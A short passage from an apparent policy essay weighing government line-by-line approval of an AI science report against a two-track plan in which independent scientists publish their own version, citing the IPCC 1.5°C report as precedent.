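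Defenders of approval can answer that arguing over the wording is useful. Delegates who have spent two days on a sentence about human control understand it better than ministers who received it by email, and many of them will work on AI in other negotiations. If the sentence survived, it would be more striking than the same words from 40 scientists, because governments with large AI industries had strong reasons to remove it and did not. Some governments might still refuse to endorse it, as four did with the IPCC's report on 1.5°C. Under the two-track plan, nobody would have to wait for the delegates, because the independent scientists would already have published their own version.
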